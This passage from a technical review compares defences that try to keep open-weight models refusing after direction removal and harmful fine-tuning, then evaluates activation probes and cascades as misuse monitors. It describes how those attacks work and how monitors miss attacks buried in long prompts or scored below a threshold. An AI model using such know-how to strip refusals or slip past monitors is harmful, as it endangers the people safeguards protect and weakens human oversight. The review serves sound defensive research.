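The recovery edits restore the gap between harmful and harmless prompts at the next layer. INSEP, the method of Brugere and colleagues, trains the model to refuse without this gap. It measures each activation's score along the current difference in means, at the last token of the prompt, and calculates:

separability = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score)² / (variance of harmful scores + variance of harmless scores)

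If the two groups' scores have means of 4 and 1 and both variances are 1, separability is 3²/2 = 4.5. If training moves the means to 2.1 and 1.9 without changing the variances, separability falls to 0.2²/2 = 0.02, and the two groups' scores almost completely overlap. Shrinking all the activations equally doesn't lower separability. Halving them, for example, halves both the gap between the means and the spread of the scores.

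Separability can be low across all prompts but high for some of them. For example, if four harmful prompts score 1, 2, 5 and 6, and four harmless ones score 0, 1, 3 and 4, separability is only 0.33 for all eight, but 50 for the harmful prompts at 5 and 6 and the harmless ones at 0 and 1. INSEP therefore draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at each training step and trains on the 64 of each that are most separable.

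To choose the prompts, the method first finds the axis along which the harmful prompts lie furthest from the harmless average, relative to their spread. It has to fix this axis first because an activation has more numbers than the batch has prompts, so some direction would perfectly separate any selection. Each group has about 10³⁷ possible subsets, but Brugere and colleagues prove that the best one is always a run of prompts with neighbouring scores. That leaves 65 possible runs per group, or 65 × 65 = 4,225 combinations.

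The loss balances separability against three kinds of behaviour:

loss = λ₁ × (separability / its starting value) + λ₂ × refusal loss + λ₃ × compliance loss + λ₄ × forced-opening loss

The separability term averages separability over the layers where it is highest, and the λs set the weight of each term. The refusal loss is the negative log probability of the original model's refusals to harmful prompts, and the compliance loss is the negative log probability of its answers to harmless prompts. The forced-opening loss trains the model to give the same refusals after a compliant opening drawn at random from a pool of 86. Brugere and colleagues leave out prompts that the original model handled wrongly, so that training doesn't reinforce its mistakes.

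Without the behavioural losses, low separability would be easy to achieve but useless. Existing methods for linear concept erasure change activations until no linear classifier can detect a given concept. One method repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the direction it finds. Another calculates the smallest change that defeats every linear classifier. If a developer erased the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in this way, the later layers would lose the signal they use to refuse, which is what the attacker wants. INSEP has to move that information into a form that the difference in means misses, such as a nonlinear pattern. This may also hide the information from a probe that monitors the same direction.

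Brugere and colleagues built a benchmark to compare INSEP with six other defences. After direction removal on a Qwen 2.5 model with seven billion weights, the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.05 with INSEP and 0.80 without any defence.

### Other ways to find the direction

Tests of all five methods mostly use attacks that start from differences between average activations. Truong tested only the standard attack, and Abu Shairah and colleagues varied the layer and position but not the estimator. Gao and colleagues say they didn't test alternatives such as medians or classifiers that account for the spread within each group. Brugere and colleagues went further and tested an attack that removes several local directions, which scored 0.08 against INSEP on the same Qwen model, and an automated search, which scored 0.17.

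Attackers pose a more serious challenge when they ignore averages and look for whatever changes the model's behaviour. A model that still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones has to distinguish them somewhere, and this distinction has to affect its output. The optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues looks for what changes behaviour, so it doesn't need the two groups of requests to have different averages. Coalson and Hong often found it the stronger attack on defended models. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who re-optimises the direction on a model trained with INSEP. This seems to be the most important missing test for all these methods.

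An attacker who finds a nonlinear refusal mechanism might still be unable to remove it. Deleting a direction is a simple edit that leaves most of the model intact, but a nonlinear mechanism may have no equivalent edit. Brugere and colleagues know of no weight-editing attack that estimates refusal nonlinearly, though they expect one to appear.

Attackers can also fine-tune the model without estimating the refusal direction. In a small test outside their main benchmark, Brugere and colleagues tried 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on a Llama model with one billion weights. The harm score was 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without any defence.

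### What has to stay secret

All these defences depend on the attacker not having the original weights, because someone with the original model can attack that instead. Truong says this explicitly. LAT, fail-closed training and any other defence built into the weights have the same limitation, so a developer has to apply the defence before the first release.

This limits one use that Muhamed and colleagues propose for DDO. They suggest that hosting platforms could harden the many modified models that users upload, since each optimisation run takes only minutes. People who download a hardened copy would get a model whose refusals are harder to remove, but this wouldn't stop an attacker who can get the unprotected version elsewhere.

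The methods differ more in whether knowing how they work helps an attacker. AMRA, DDO and Bait-and-Recover each add specific edits that an informed attacker could try to find and reverse. Only Muhamed and colleagues report testing this. Their attacker knew about DDO and looked for the altered units by comparing each unit with the estimated refusal direction. Because the decoys had already distorted that estimate, the altered units didn't stand out, and deleting the units the attacker picked only partly restored compliance with harmful requests. But the attacker picked them using simple rules, so a better search might still find the altered units.

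Longer refusals and INSEP rely less on this kind of secrecy, because their training changes how the model refuses and leaves no separate decoy or bait for an attacker to delete. An attacker who knows the method could still use that knowledge to decide where to measure, or to avoid relying on a difference in means.

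## Head-to-head comparisons of the trained defences

The defences described so far are hard to rank because each team chose its own attacks, models and judge. Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan Chase surveyed earlier papers on defences against direction removal and found that none had tested more than one such attack, four rival defences or five models. To compare INSEP with its rivals, they retrained seven defences and attacked them all in the same way.

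### The benchmark

The comparison of INSEP with six other trained defences used eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion weights, from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. The other defences were ReFAT, AMRA, representation rerouting, LAT, ART and Booster. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced ART, which removes the refusal direction at the layer where its removal does the most damage and trains the model to avoid harmful answers without it. Booster is meant to limit the effect of harmful fine-tuning.

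Four of the five attacks edit the weights: plain direction removal, a version that also adds a fixed offset, removal of several local directions, and an automated search over edits. The fifth is a forced opening. The prompts used to score harm don't appear in any defence's training data or among the prompts the attacks use to estimate a direction.

Brugere and colleagues trained each defence three times per model, with different random seeds. They also repeated three of the attacks on each trained copy with fresh samples of prompts, which gave 33 measurements of harm per defence and model. These repeats matter because some defences' results vary widely. AMRA's overall score on one Qwen model averaged 0.42 with a standard error of 0.20, so a single training run could have made it look either effective or useless.

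### The composite score

The overall score, or composite, multiplies three numbers:

composite = (1 − average harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of the general knowledge score kept)

A classifier rates the harm of each answer from 0 to 1, and the last factor can't exceed 1. Taking the lowest of the three behavioural measures prevents fluent text from making up for refusing everything.

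On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, INSEP's harm scores under the five attacks were 0.056, 0.052, 0.076, 0.171 and 0.022, an average of 0.0754. Its weakest behavioural measure was 0.936, because it refused 6.4 per cent of harmless requests. It lost no general knowledge. Its composite score is therefore (1 − 0.0754) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.865. AMRA's average harm was lower, at 0.063, but only 52.7 per cent of its answers addressed the question, and it kept 84.8 per cent of the knowledge score. Its composite score is 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.848 ≈ 0.419.

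| Defence on Qwen 2.5 | Average harm | Harm under the best attack | Weakest behavioural measure | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.075 | 0.171 | 0.936 | 0.865 |
| ART | 0.351 | 0.598 | 0.942 | 0.607 |
| Booster | 0.382 | 0.770 | 0.949 | 0.552 |
| LAT | 0.355 | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.533 |
| None | 0.504 | 0.847 | 0.949 | 0.470 |
| Rerouting | 0.517 | 0.909 | 0.950 | 0.459 |
| AMRA | 0.063 | 0.117 | 0.527 | 0.419 |
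| ReFAT | 0.696 | 0.847 | 0.961 | 0.292 |

By this measure, the undefended model did better than the models trained with rerouting, AMRA or ReFAT. But the composite score depends on how it weights harm against usefulness. A model that never gives a harmful answer but refuses half of all harmless requests scores 0.5, and so does a perfectly useful model with an average harm of 0.5 under attack. Few developers would consider the two equally good, so the separate harm and usefulness scores are more informative than the total.

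### Average harm and the attacker's best choice

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so Brugere and colleagues also calculated the composite using the highest of the five harm scores instead of the average. The table shows both versions, averaged over the models. It also shows how many models had a lower composite with each defence than without one, using average harm.

| Defence | Composite, average harm | Composite, best attack | Models on which it scored below no defence |
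|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 |
| Rerouting | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | – |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 of 7 |

Every defence except INSEP made at least one model worse. Switching to the best attack lowered LAT's composite score the most, by 58 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for INSEP. On Qwen, LAT almost completely stopped forced openings, with a harm score of 0.002, but the automated search reached 0.862.

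The strongest attack also depends on the defence. The automated search was the strongest attack on every undefended model, but removing several local directions was the strongest on four of the eight models defended with INSEP. If a study tests only one attack, its ranking of defences therefore depends partly on which attack it used.

INSEP did worst on the Mistral model, where its harm scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.37. Under the best attack on that model, rerouting did slightly better than INSEP (a composite score of 0.581 against 0.559), even though 38 per cent of the rerouted model's answers were incoherent.

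### Broken models that look safe

On six of the eight models, another defence led to lower average harm than INSEP but also damaged the model. After LAT, the small Llama model refused 86 per cent of harmless prompts, and its general knowledge score fell from 47 to 31 per cent. AMRA reduced average harm on a small Gemma model to 0.007, but only 17 per cent of the model's answers were direct and 19 per cent were coherent. When a user asked how to make a replica document for a prank, a model with AMRA announced a document and then repeated the document's number in two languages.

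Evasive answers are harder to notice than gibberish. On the small Llama model, ART left over-refusal at 17 per cent and coherence at 98 per cent, but the model avoided the question in a third of its answers. When asked for help with a controversial blog headline, for example, it replied that it wasn't sure what "controversial" meant.

To see how evasion affects scoring, Brugere and colleagues used both a phrase matcher and a judge model to assess ART's answers to 500 harmful prompts. The two disagreed on 180 answers, and a manual check found that 163 of these were evasive replies containing no refusal phrase. The researchers then encouraged the model to continue or repeated the request. None of the 163 conversations produced a harmful answer, and in 159 the model repeated its reply word for word. ART's evasions therefore withhold harmful content, but people with harmless questions can also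 get evasive replies.

Judging by harm alone can also mislead a developer who is tuning a defence. When Brugere and colleagues trained INSEP without the loss that preserves ordinary answers, average harm on Qwen fell from 0.056 to 0.031, but this version refused 29 per cent of harmless requests and its composite score fell from 0.878 to 0.486.

Even the composite can miss some kinds of damage, because it measures ability only with a general knowledge test. Xie and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model's score on school mathematics fell from 75.4 to 42.8 per cent with rerouting, but only to 72.4 per cent with DeepRefusal. A benchmark that included mathematics or programming might rank the defences differently.

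### Why the results differ from the original papers

Some of the apparent conflicts arise because the papers tested different attacks. The papers that introduced LAT, rerouting and Booster didn't test the removal of a refusal direction, so a poor result against it doesn't contradict them. LAT's success against forced openings held up well, and its average harm of 0.003 over the eight models was the lowest of any defence. Truong had also found that, after direction removal, a larger Gemma model's refusal score was almost the same with rerouting as with no defence. In the benchmark, the small Gemma model's harm score after plain direction removal was about the same with rerouting (0.123) as without it (0.121).

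Default settings explain more of the differences in results. Brugere and colleagues ran nearly every rival defence at its published settings on every model. On Qwen, the rerouted model's harm scores were almost identical to the undefended model's under four of the five attacks, which suggests that the training barely changed it. Assogba and colleagues had found that rerouting changed the same Qwen model a great deal, with both good and bad effects. ART's published learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was meant for training the whole model. Brugere and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which they say needs a higher rate. They raised it on two models but left it unchanged on the other six, so ART's scores on those six may be too low.

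A search over 100 combinations of settings for each of five defences on Qwen produced best composite scores of 0.949 for INSEP, 0.763 for rerouting, 0.743 for AMRA, 0.730 for ART and 0.398 for ReFAT. Poor default settings therefore account for much of the weakness of rerouting and AMRA on this model, though not of ReFAT. These figures come from single training runs, and the search optimised a score that included only two of the attacks. The best rerouted model still had a harm score of 0.824 after plain direction removal, an obvious weakness that its high composite does not reflect.

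The benchmark most clearly contradicts the original results for ReFAT. Yu and colleagues reported that, on a Mistral model attacked with direction removal, ReFAT reduced harmful answers from 86 to 21 per cent. In the benchmark, it reduced harm only from 0.72 to 0.59 on a Mistral model of the same size, and it raised harm from 0.12 to 0.57 on the small Gemma model. Brugere and colleagues had to rebuild the method from its description because Yu and colleagues released no code. Yu and colleagues did release the weights of a defended Llama 3 model, which Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested against other kinds of tampering in *TamperBench*. Running direction removal on those weights would be an easy way to find out whether the weaker results come from the method or the reconstruction.

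Results also depend on how a study counts successes. Kuo and colleagues found that ART lowered the success rate of direction removal on a Llama 3.1 model from 99 to 65 per cent. ART looked much stronger in Brugere and colleagues' benchmark, where harm on Qwen fell from 0.80 to 0.16. But Kuo and colleagues gave the attacker many more chances, because they counted a prompt as a success if any of dozens of edits obtained a harmful answer, whereas Brugere and colleagues had the attacker settle on one edit for all prompts.

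The choice of judge can also change the results. Hossain and colleagues scored tampered versions of Llama 3 with two judges built on the same scoring rubric. CRL, a relative of rerouting, left average harm unchanged at 0.85 according to one judge but reduced it from 0.76 to 0.70 according to the other. This disagreement is too small to explain INSEP's lead, but it could easily reorder the defences in the middle of the table.

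### How much of INSEP's lead to believe

Brugere and colleagues rank their own method, INSEP, first, but they had more opportunity to adapt it to the test. They chose its training prompts by comparing several collections on the small Llama model, using the same family of attacks, while the rival methods mostly kept their published settings. However, INSEP's default settings did not come from the later search, and two of that search's three best candidates scored below the default. INSEP's lead on Qwen therefore doesn't seem to depend on unusually careful tuning.

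Much of INSEP's advantage may have little to do with hiding the refusal direction. In one experiment on Qwen, Brugere and colleagues removed everything that targets separability and kept only the refusal, compliance and forced-opening losses. The composite score was still 0.692, higher than any rival's at default settings. The undefended model scored 0.470 and the full method 0.878, so these three losses accounted for more than half of the improvement. Reducing separability did help against the attacks it was designed for, lowering harm after plain direction removal from 0.43 to 0.05. A fairer comparison would give every defence the same refusal training and then add its distinctive part. Brugere and colleagues did this only for forced openings. Adding the forced-opening loss to ReFAT reduced harm from those attacks on Qwen from 0.53 to 0.20, compared with 0.02 for INSEP.

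Some of the attacks also seem weak. Plain direction removal gave a harm score of only 0.12 on the undefended small Gemma model, although Coalson and Hong obtained harmful answers to 91 per cent of requests when they removed a difference in means from the same model. The two studies score harm differently, but the benchmark's own automated search reached 0.85 on that model. The benchmark's attacks may be weak because they measure activations only at the last token of the prompt. In a separate test on the undefended small Llama model, measuring at other positions raised the harm score from 0.45 to as much as 0.76. When attackers could choose among five positions, the highest harm score against standard INSEP was 0.33, up from 0.15 in the main benchmark. Training INSEP at all five positions lowered this to 0.13 but took more than three times as many training steps.

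The attack prompts come largely from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts, which could make the defence look stronger than it is if it only works on familiar prompts. Brugere and colleagues checked this on the small Llama model by estimating the direction from a different collection. Harm was 0.03 with INSEP and 0.49 without it, so the overlap seems less of a concern, at least for a model of this size.

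They also tried separating the two groups of prompts along a better direction, one that accounts for the spread within each group. After INSEP training, a standard measure of separation (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.997 to 0.488 along the difference in means but remained at 0.999 along the better direction. Removing the better direction from the defended model produced a harm score of only 0.04. Brugere and colleagues think this direction reflects what the prompt is about and has little to do with the decision to refuse. A linear probe trained on the defended model could apparently still recognise harmful prompts, which is encouraging for developers who want to combine INSEP with monitoring. The test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts, though, so the result may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

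*Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes controlling what a model reveals after its refusals are gone, agrees that tests of durability are misleading unless the tester derives the attacks again on the defended model. The benchmark does this for attacks based on averages, by re-estimating the direction on each defended model, but not for attacks that optimise a direction.

INSEP's first place among seven also doesn't show that it is the best defence available, because the benchmark omits DeepRefusal, fail-closed training and longer refusals. DDO and Bait-and-Recover appeared too late to be included, and Muhamed and colleagues did not include INSEP among the trained defences they compared with DDO. INSEP's results don't seem to have been independently replicated yet.

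### Resistance to fine-tuning

Brugere and colleagues also ran a small test of harmful fine-tuning outside the main benchmark. Every defence, including INSEP, failed it, with harm scores between 0.71 and 0.79, close to the undefended model's. Even Booster, which was designed for this threat, scored 0.76.

Hossain and colleagues studied such tampering much more thoroughly. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama 3, against nine kinds of tampering. Eight of these fine-tuned the model, in some cases on harmless data, and the ninth disturbed its internal representations while it ran. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its general knowledge score.

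That limit matters because tampering can also damage a model's capabilities. Without it, the version of one Qwen 3 model that appeared most harmful had dropped from 59 to 18 per cent on the knowledge test. Such a model may comply with every harmful request and still be of little use to an attacker.

Even with the limit in place, at least one attack raised the harm score of every model above 0.74. The released versions of Llama 3 with ReFAT, rerouting and LAT gave no clear protection. Another defended version used TAR, which simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning during training and then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still refuse after such fine-tuning. TAR reduced the worst harm score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's knowledge score before any attack from about 45 per cent to 18 per cent. Answers in the wrong format caused part of this drop, but the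 score rose only to 24 per cent when a judge model accepted them.

Hossain and colleagues also retrained seven defences on three models with about eight billion weights each. On the two chat models, four of the defences, including Booster and CRL, left average harm after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two other defences cut the Llama models' knowledge scores below 10 per cent, but harm after tampering was still at least 0.70.

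Tuning the defences helped only against a weaker attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps with 2 per cent harmful data and tuned Booster against that attack, the harm score on a Qwen 3 model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, Booster and a version of TAR had harm scores of at least 0.82 on every model, tuned or not. Several of the original papers assumed weak attackers, which could explain some of their optimistic results. The result against the weaker attack also means that a defence might still stop someone from accidentally weakening a model's refusals.

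Defences against fine-tuning can't replace defences against direction removal, or vice versa, but a developer can combine them. Kuo and colleagues tested both attacks on Llama 3.1. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Defence | Harmful fine-tuning | Direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

Combining ART with TAR keeps most of the benefit of each, but both attacks still succeed far too often for a developer to rely on it. ART's effect on over-refusal was uneven. In a small Gemma model, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 0 to 11 per cent when used alone, but lowered them from 13.5 to 5 per cent when added to TAR.

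Tests that tamper with a model may also help developers who don't release its weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) used 11 attacks to test eight methods for removing knowledge and nine safety-trained models. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks that the researchers had held back, so a developer could use tampering to look for weaknesses that searching through prompts had missed.

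Casper and colleagues found no tampering evaluations in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only such model they know of whose developer reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

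## Offline tests of probes as misuse monitors

The developer of a hosted model can run a probe on every request, including those the model should refuse but would answer. An offline test runs the probe on stored, labelled prompts before its flags affect any users.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind carried out the main study of this kind, and their findings informed the probes that Google later added to Gemini. They tested whether probes could detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, using activations from one layer halfway through the model. They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, and deliberately tested them on different kinds of prompts, because a deployed probe will be used on prompts that its developer didn't anticipate.

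### From token scores to one verdict

Averaging is only one way to combine a probe's token scores. If the n tokens of a prompt have scores s₁ to sₙ, the main options are:

- Mean: (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n.
- Attention-weighted mean: (e^a₁ × s₁ + … + e^aₙ × sₙ) / (e^a₁ + … + e^aₙ), where a is a second learned score for how much each token matters.
- Maximum: the highest single score.
- Maximum of rolling means: the average of every run of w neighbouring tokens, then the highest of these averages. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, introduced this rule for probes.

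Suppose the probe flags any prompt whose mean token score is above zero. A harmful passage has ten tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. With ten other tokens, the mean is (50 − 10)/20 = 2, and the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 other tokens, the mean is almost exactly −1, and the probe doesn't flag it.

With attention weighting, the problem still occurs, but only in longer prompts. If a is 6 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token counts e⁶ ≈ 403 times as much as a harmless one. The weighted mean is 3.8 with 1,000 harmless tokens, but it falls below zero after about 20,000 and reaches −0.97 at 900,000. Training only on short prompts does little to push the probe toward larger weights.

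The maximum is 5 however long the prompt is, but every extra token adds another chance of a stray high score. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens would have a 59 per cent chance of a false flag. Rolling means reduce this risk because several neighbouring tokens have to score highly together. In a window of ten, one stray 5 and nine scores of −1 average −0.4, while the harmful passage still averages 5.

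The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected first passes each activation through a small nonlinear network, so it isn't a linear probe. It then applies attention weighting within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

### Harmful requests in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues made long test prompts by adding code from public repositories to short requests. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They discarded most of the harmful long prompts because the requests in them also appeared in the training data.

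The probes were compared with Gemini models that read and classified each prompt. The table gives error rates in per cent. The "moving average" row uses a linear probe trained with the mean. At test time, this probe keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half, and its score is the highest value the average reaches. The "maximum" row uses the sum of the maxima of several scores.

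| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Maximum | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| Rolling (selected) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
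| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 |

The first two rows are good evidence that averaging causes the failure on long prompts. Both probes learned their weights in the same way, but changing how they combine the scores cut missed long attacks from 99.1 to 1.7 per cent. It also produced many more false positives. The attention probe's failure is consistent with the worked example, although the paper's text describes the probe's problem on long prompts as flagging too much.

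The linear probes may be weaker than they need to be. On public datasets, with a different model, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while an earlier team's linear classifier reached 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings they had chosen for larger probes. Those settings could explain some of the linear probe's errors on short prompts, but hardly its 99.1 per cent miss rate on long ones.

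Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the memory of the processors used for training, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. The rolling probe was nearly as accurate after training on short prompts alone. This saving matters most to developers who try many designs. Kramár and colleagues' automated search generated and tested about 2,500 designs, and the best one also relied on maxima.

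Language models that read the text can also miss harmful content in long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, missed 55 per cent of the long attacks. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) likewise reports that models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences in a text as the number of harmless ones grew. Length also favours the maximum in detecting false statements in a model's answers. In one model tested in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

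The selected probe struggled with attacks that unfolded over several turns, as well as with long prompts. It missed 26 per cent of these multi-turn attacks, compared with 14 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 41 of its training examples were multi-turn attacks, so adding more might help. The probe did better than Flash on harmless questions about cybersecurity, flagging 7 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for Flash.

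### How many flags are right

The selected probe flags 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts and misses 8.6 per cent of short attacks. Kramár and colleagues don't report how common attacks are. At the rate assumed in the earlier example, one harmful request in 10,000, the probe would flag about 91 of the 100 harmful requests in a million and about 6,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones:

share of flags that are right = 91 / (91 + 6,999) ≈ 1.3 per cent

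For half the flags to be right at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009 per cent, or one harmless request in 11,000. Such a low rate would be hard to measure, because a probe that achieved it would flag only about three of the roughly 33,000 prompts in the study's largest harmless test set.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but makes the probe miss more attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by weighting false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. An earlier version weighted them 50 times as heavily, and the probe's false positive rate on short prompts was 0.2 per cent instead of 0.7. At the assumed prevalence, still only about 4 per cent of flags would be right at that lower rate. The probe also missed twice as many short attacks (17 per cent) and three times as many long ones (10 per cent).

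A developer who blocked every flagged request would therefore mostly block harmless users. It makes more sense to have a second model review flagged requests, which would take little compute because the probe flags so little traffic. If Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed all 7,090 flagged requests with the error rates in the table, and its errors were independent of the probe's, about 84 harmful and 21 harmless requests would remain flagged, so 80 per cent of the final flags would be correct. The true figure would probably be lower, since Flash may well misclassify some of the same prompts as the probe.

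### Cascades

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds. It treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above the upper one. It sends prompts with scores in between to a language model.

In their main example, the cascade sends about 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though an appendix gives the figure as about 3 per cent. The cascade's weighted error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars for most versions overlap, and the researchers used the test results to find the best share of cases to send on. The evidence is therefore stronger for lower cost than for better accuracy.

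Past a certain point, sending more cases to Flash made the results worse, because Flash replaced correct probe decisions with wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more attacks than Flash and cost more to run, so pairing it with the probe gave worse results at every cost level.

A cascade could also choose at random between two pairs of thresholds, which gives finer control over how much compute it uses. Kramár and colleagues show that the cascade with the lowest error doesn't need this randomness. This helps security, because an attacker could resend the same request to a randomised cascade until it got through.

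An attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the language model in the second stage, so that model can't correct the mistake, however capable it is. A developer could lower the threshold, but each reduction sends more harmless traffic to the expensive model.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues looked for a broader category than misuse. They trained probes on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment or investments. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and requests written to provoke harmful answers.

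McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of language-model classifiers with 8 to 12 billion weights, and used about a millionth of the computation. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, however, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55 per cent. The researchers conclude that neither would be suitable as the only monitor if false positives directly affected users.

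Half of the test examples were high-stakes, which also makes the probe look more reliable than it would be on ordinary traffic. With this mix, if a probe catches 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations at a 1 per cent false positive rate, about 98 per cent of its flags are correct. If only one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, about 30 per cent would be correct. The test set also left out ambiguous conversations, which a deployed monitor would have to judge.

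In this study the mean and the attention-weighted mean worked best, and the maximum and rolling means usually did worse. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. By contrast, when a cyberattack request is buried in code, all the evidence is in a few tokens. No single rule suits both tasks, so a developer has to test the rules on the kind of harm and the length of prompt that the probe will be used for.

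Handwritten examples showed that the probe relied on some shallow cues. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without the word "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the scores of high-stakes prompts, as did putting a harmless request before the serious one. Adding 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance, so developers may be able to fix some of these errors with little extra data once they find them.

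### From scores to alarms

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, but a monitor also needs a threshold, which the developer has to choose before seeing the traffic. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors with thresholds fixed in advance. On the high-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues, a monitor that combined activations with features of the text had an AUROC of 0.957. With a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5 per cent, it detected only 64 per cent of high-stakes inputs.

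Part of this loss comes from the number of harmless examples available for setting the threshold. Suppose a developer wants 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of harmless cases will score above it. The most cautious choice is the highest score among m harmless examples. This choice fails if all m examples happen to fall in the lower-scoring 95 per cent of harmless cases, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. That probability must be no more than 0.05:

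m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The developer therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless examples. A limit of 1 per cent requires 299, and a limit of 0.01 per cent, close to the limit needed in the base-rate example, requires about 30,000.

Gao had 69 harmless examples for setting the threshold in the high-stakes test, so the threshold had to be the highest score among them. This was stricter than necessary and flagged only 0.7 per cent of the harmless test inputs. A larger set of examples might have allowed a lower threshold that caught more high-stakes inputs.

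False alarms also accumulate when a probe checks the same task repeatedly. This matters for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. If each check has a 5 per cent false positive rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

If a probe wrongly flags 5 per cent of checks on harmless tasks, and its errors are independent, it will flag 64 per cent of harmless tasks at least once over 20 checks. The errors may not be independent, though. If the same tasks set off the probe every time, the false-alarm rate per task stays at 5 per cent. A developer can't work out the rate per task from the rate per check, so they have to measure it on whole tasks.

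Gao then tested whether probes could predict when an agent built on a small Qwen model would follow instructions planted in tool results. The agent attempted each case ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across attempts, but with a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once.

The main probe in that test used a different token position and had a lower AUROC. Its threshold was set for at most 10 per cent false alarms, but it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 19 per cent. The test cases probably didn't resemble those used to set the threshold, since a result this bad would have had a probability of only about 0.2 per cent if they had. The same problem affected the maximum probe in the Gemini study, whose threshold produced few false positives on ordinary short prompts but many on long ones.

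These agent results come from one small model, with fewer unsafe cases than Gao had planned. They show that a monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm, but not how often this happens. In a fourth test, with an agent using business software, Gao had only 23 harmless examples for calibration and chose not to set a threshold. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, but this should not be counted as a false positive rate of zero.

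### Does the probe need the original activations?

A model calculates its activations from text, so anyone with the text and the weights can recalculate them. Gao proves that activations can't contain any information about future behaviour beyond what is in the full text. A small probe may still find this information more easily in the activations than a text classifier would in the text.

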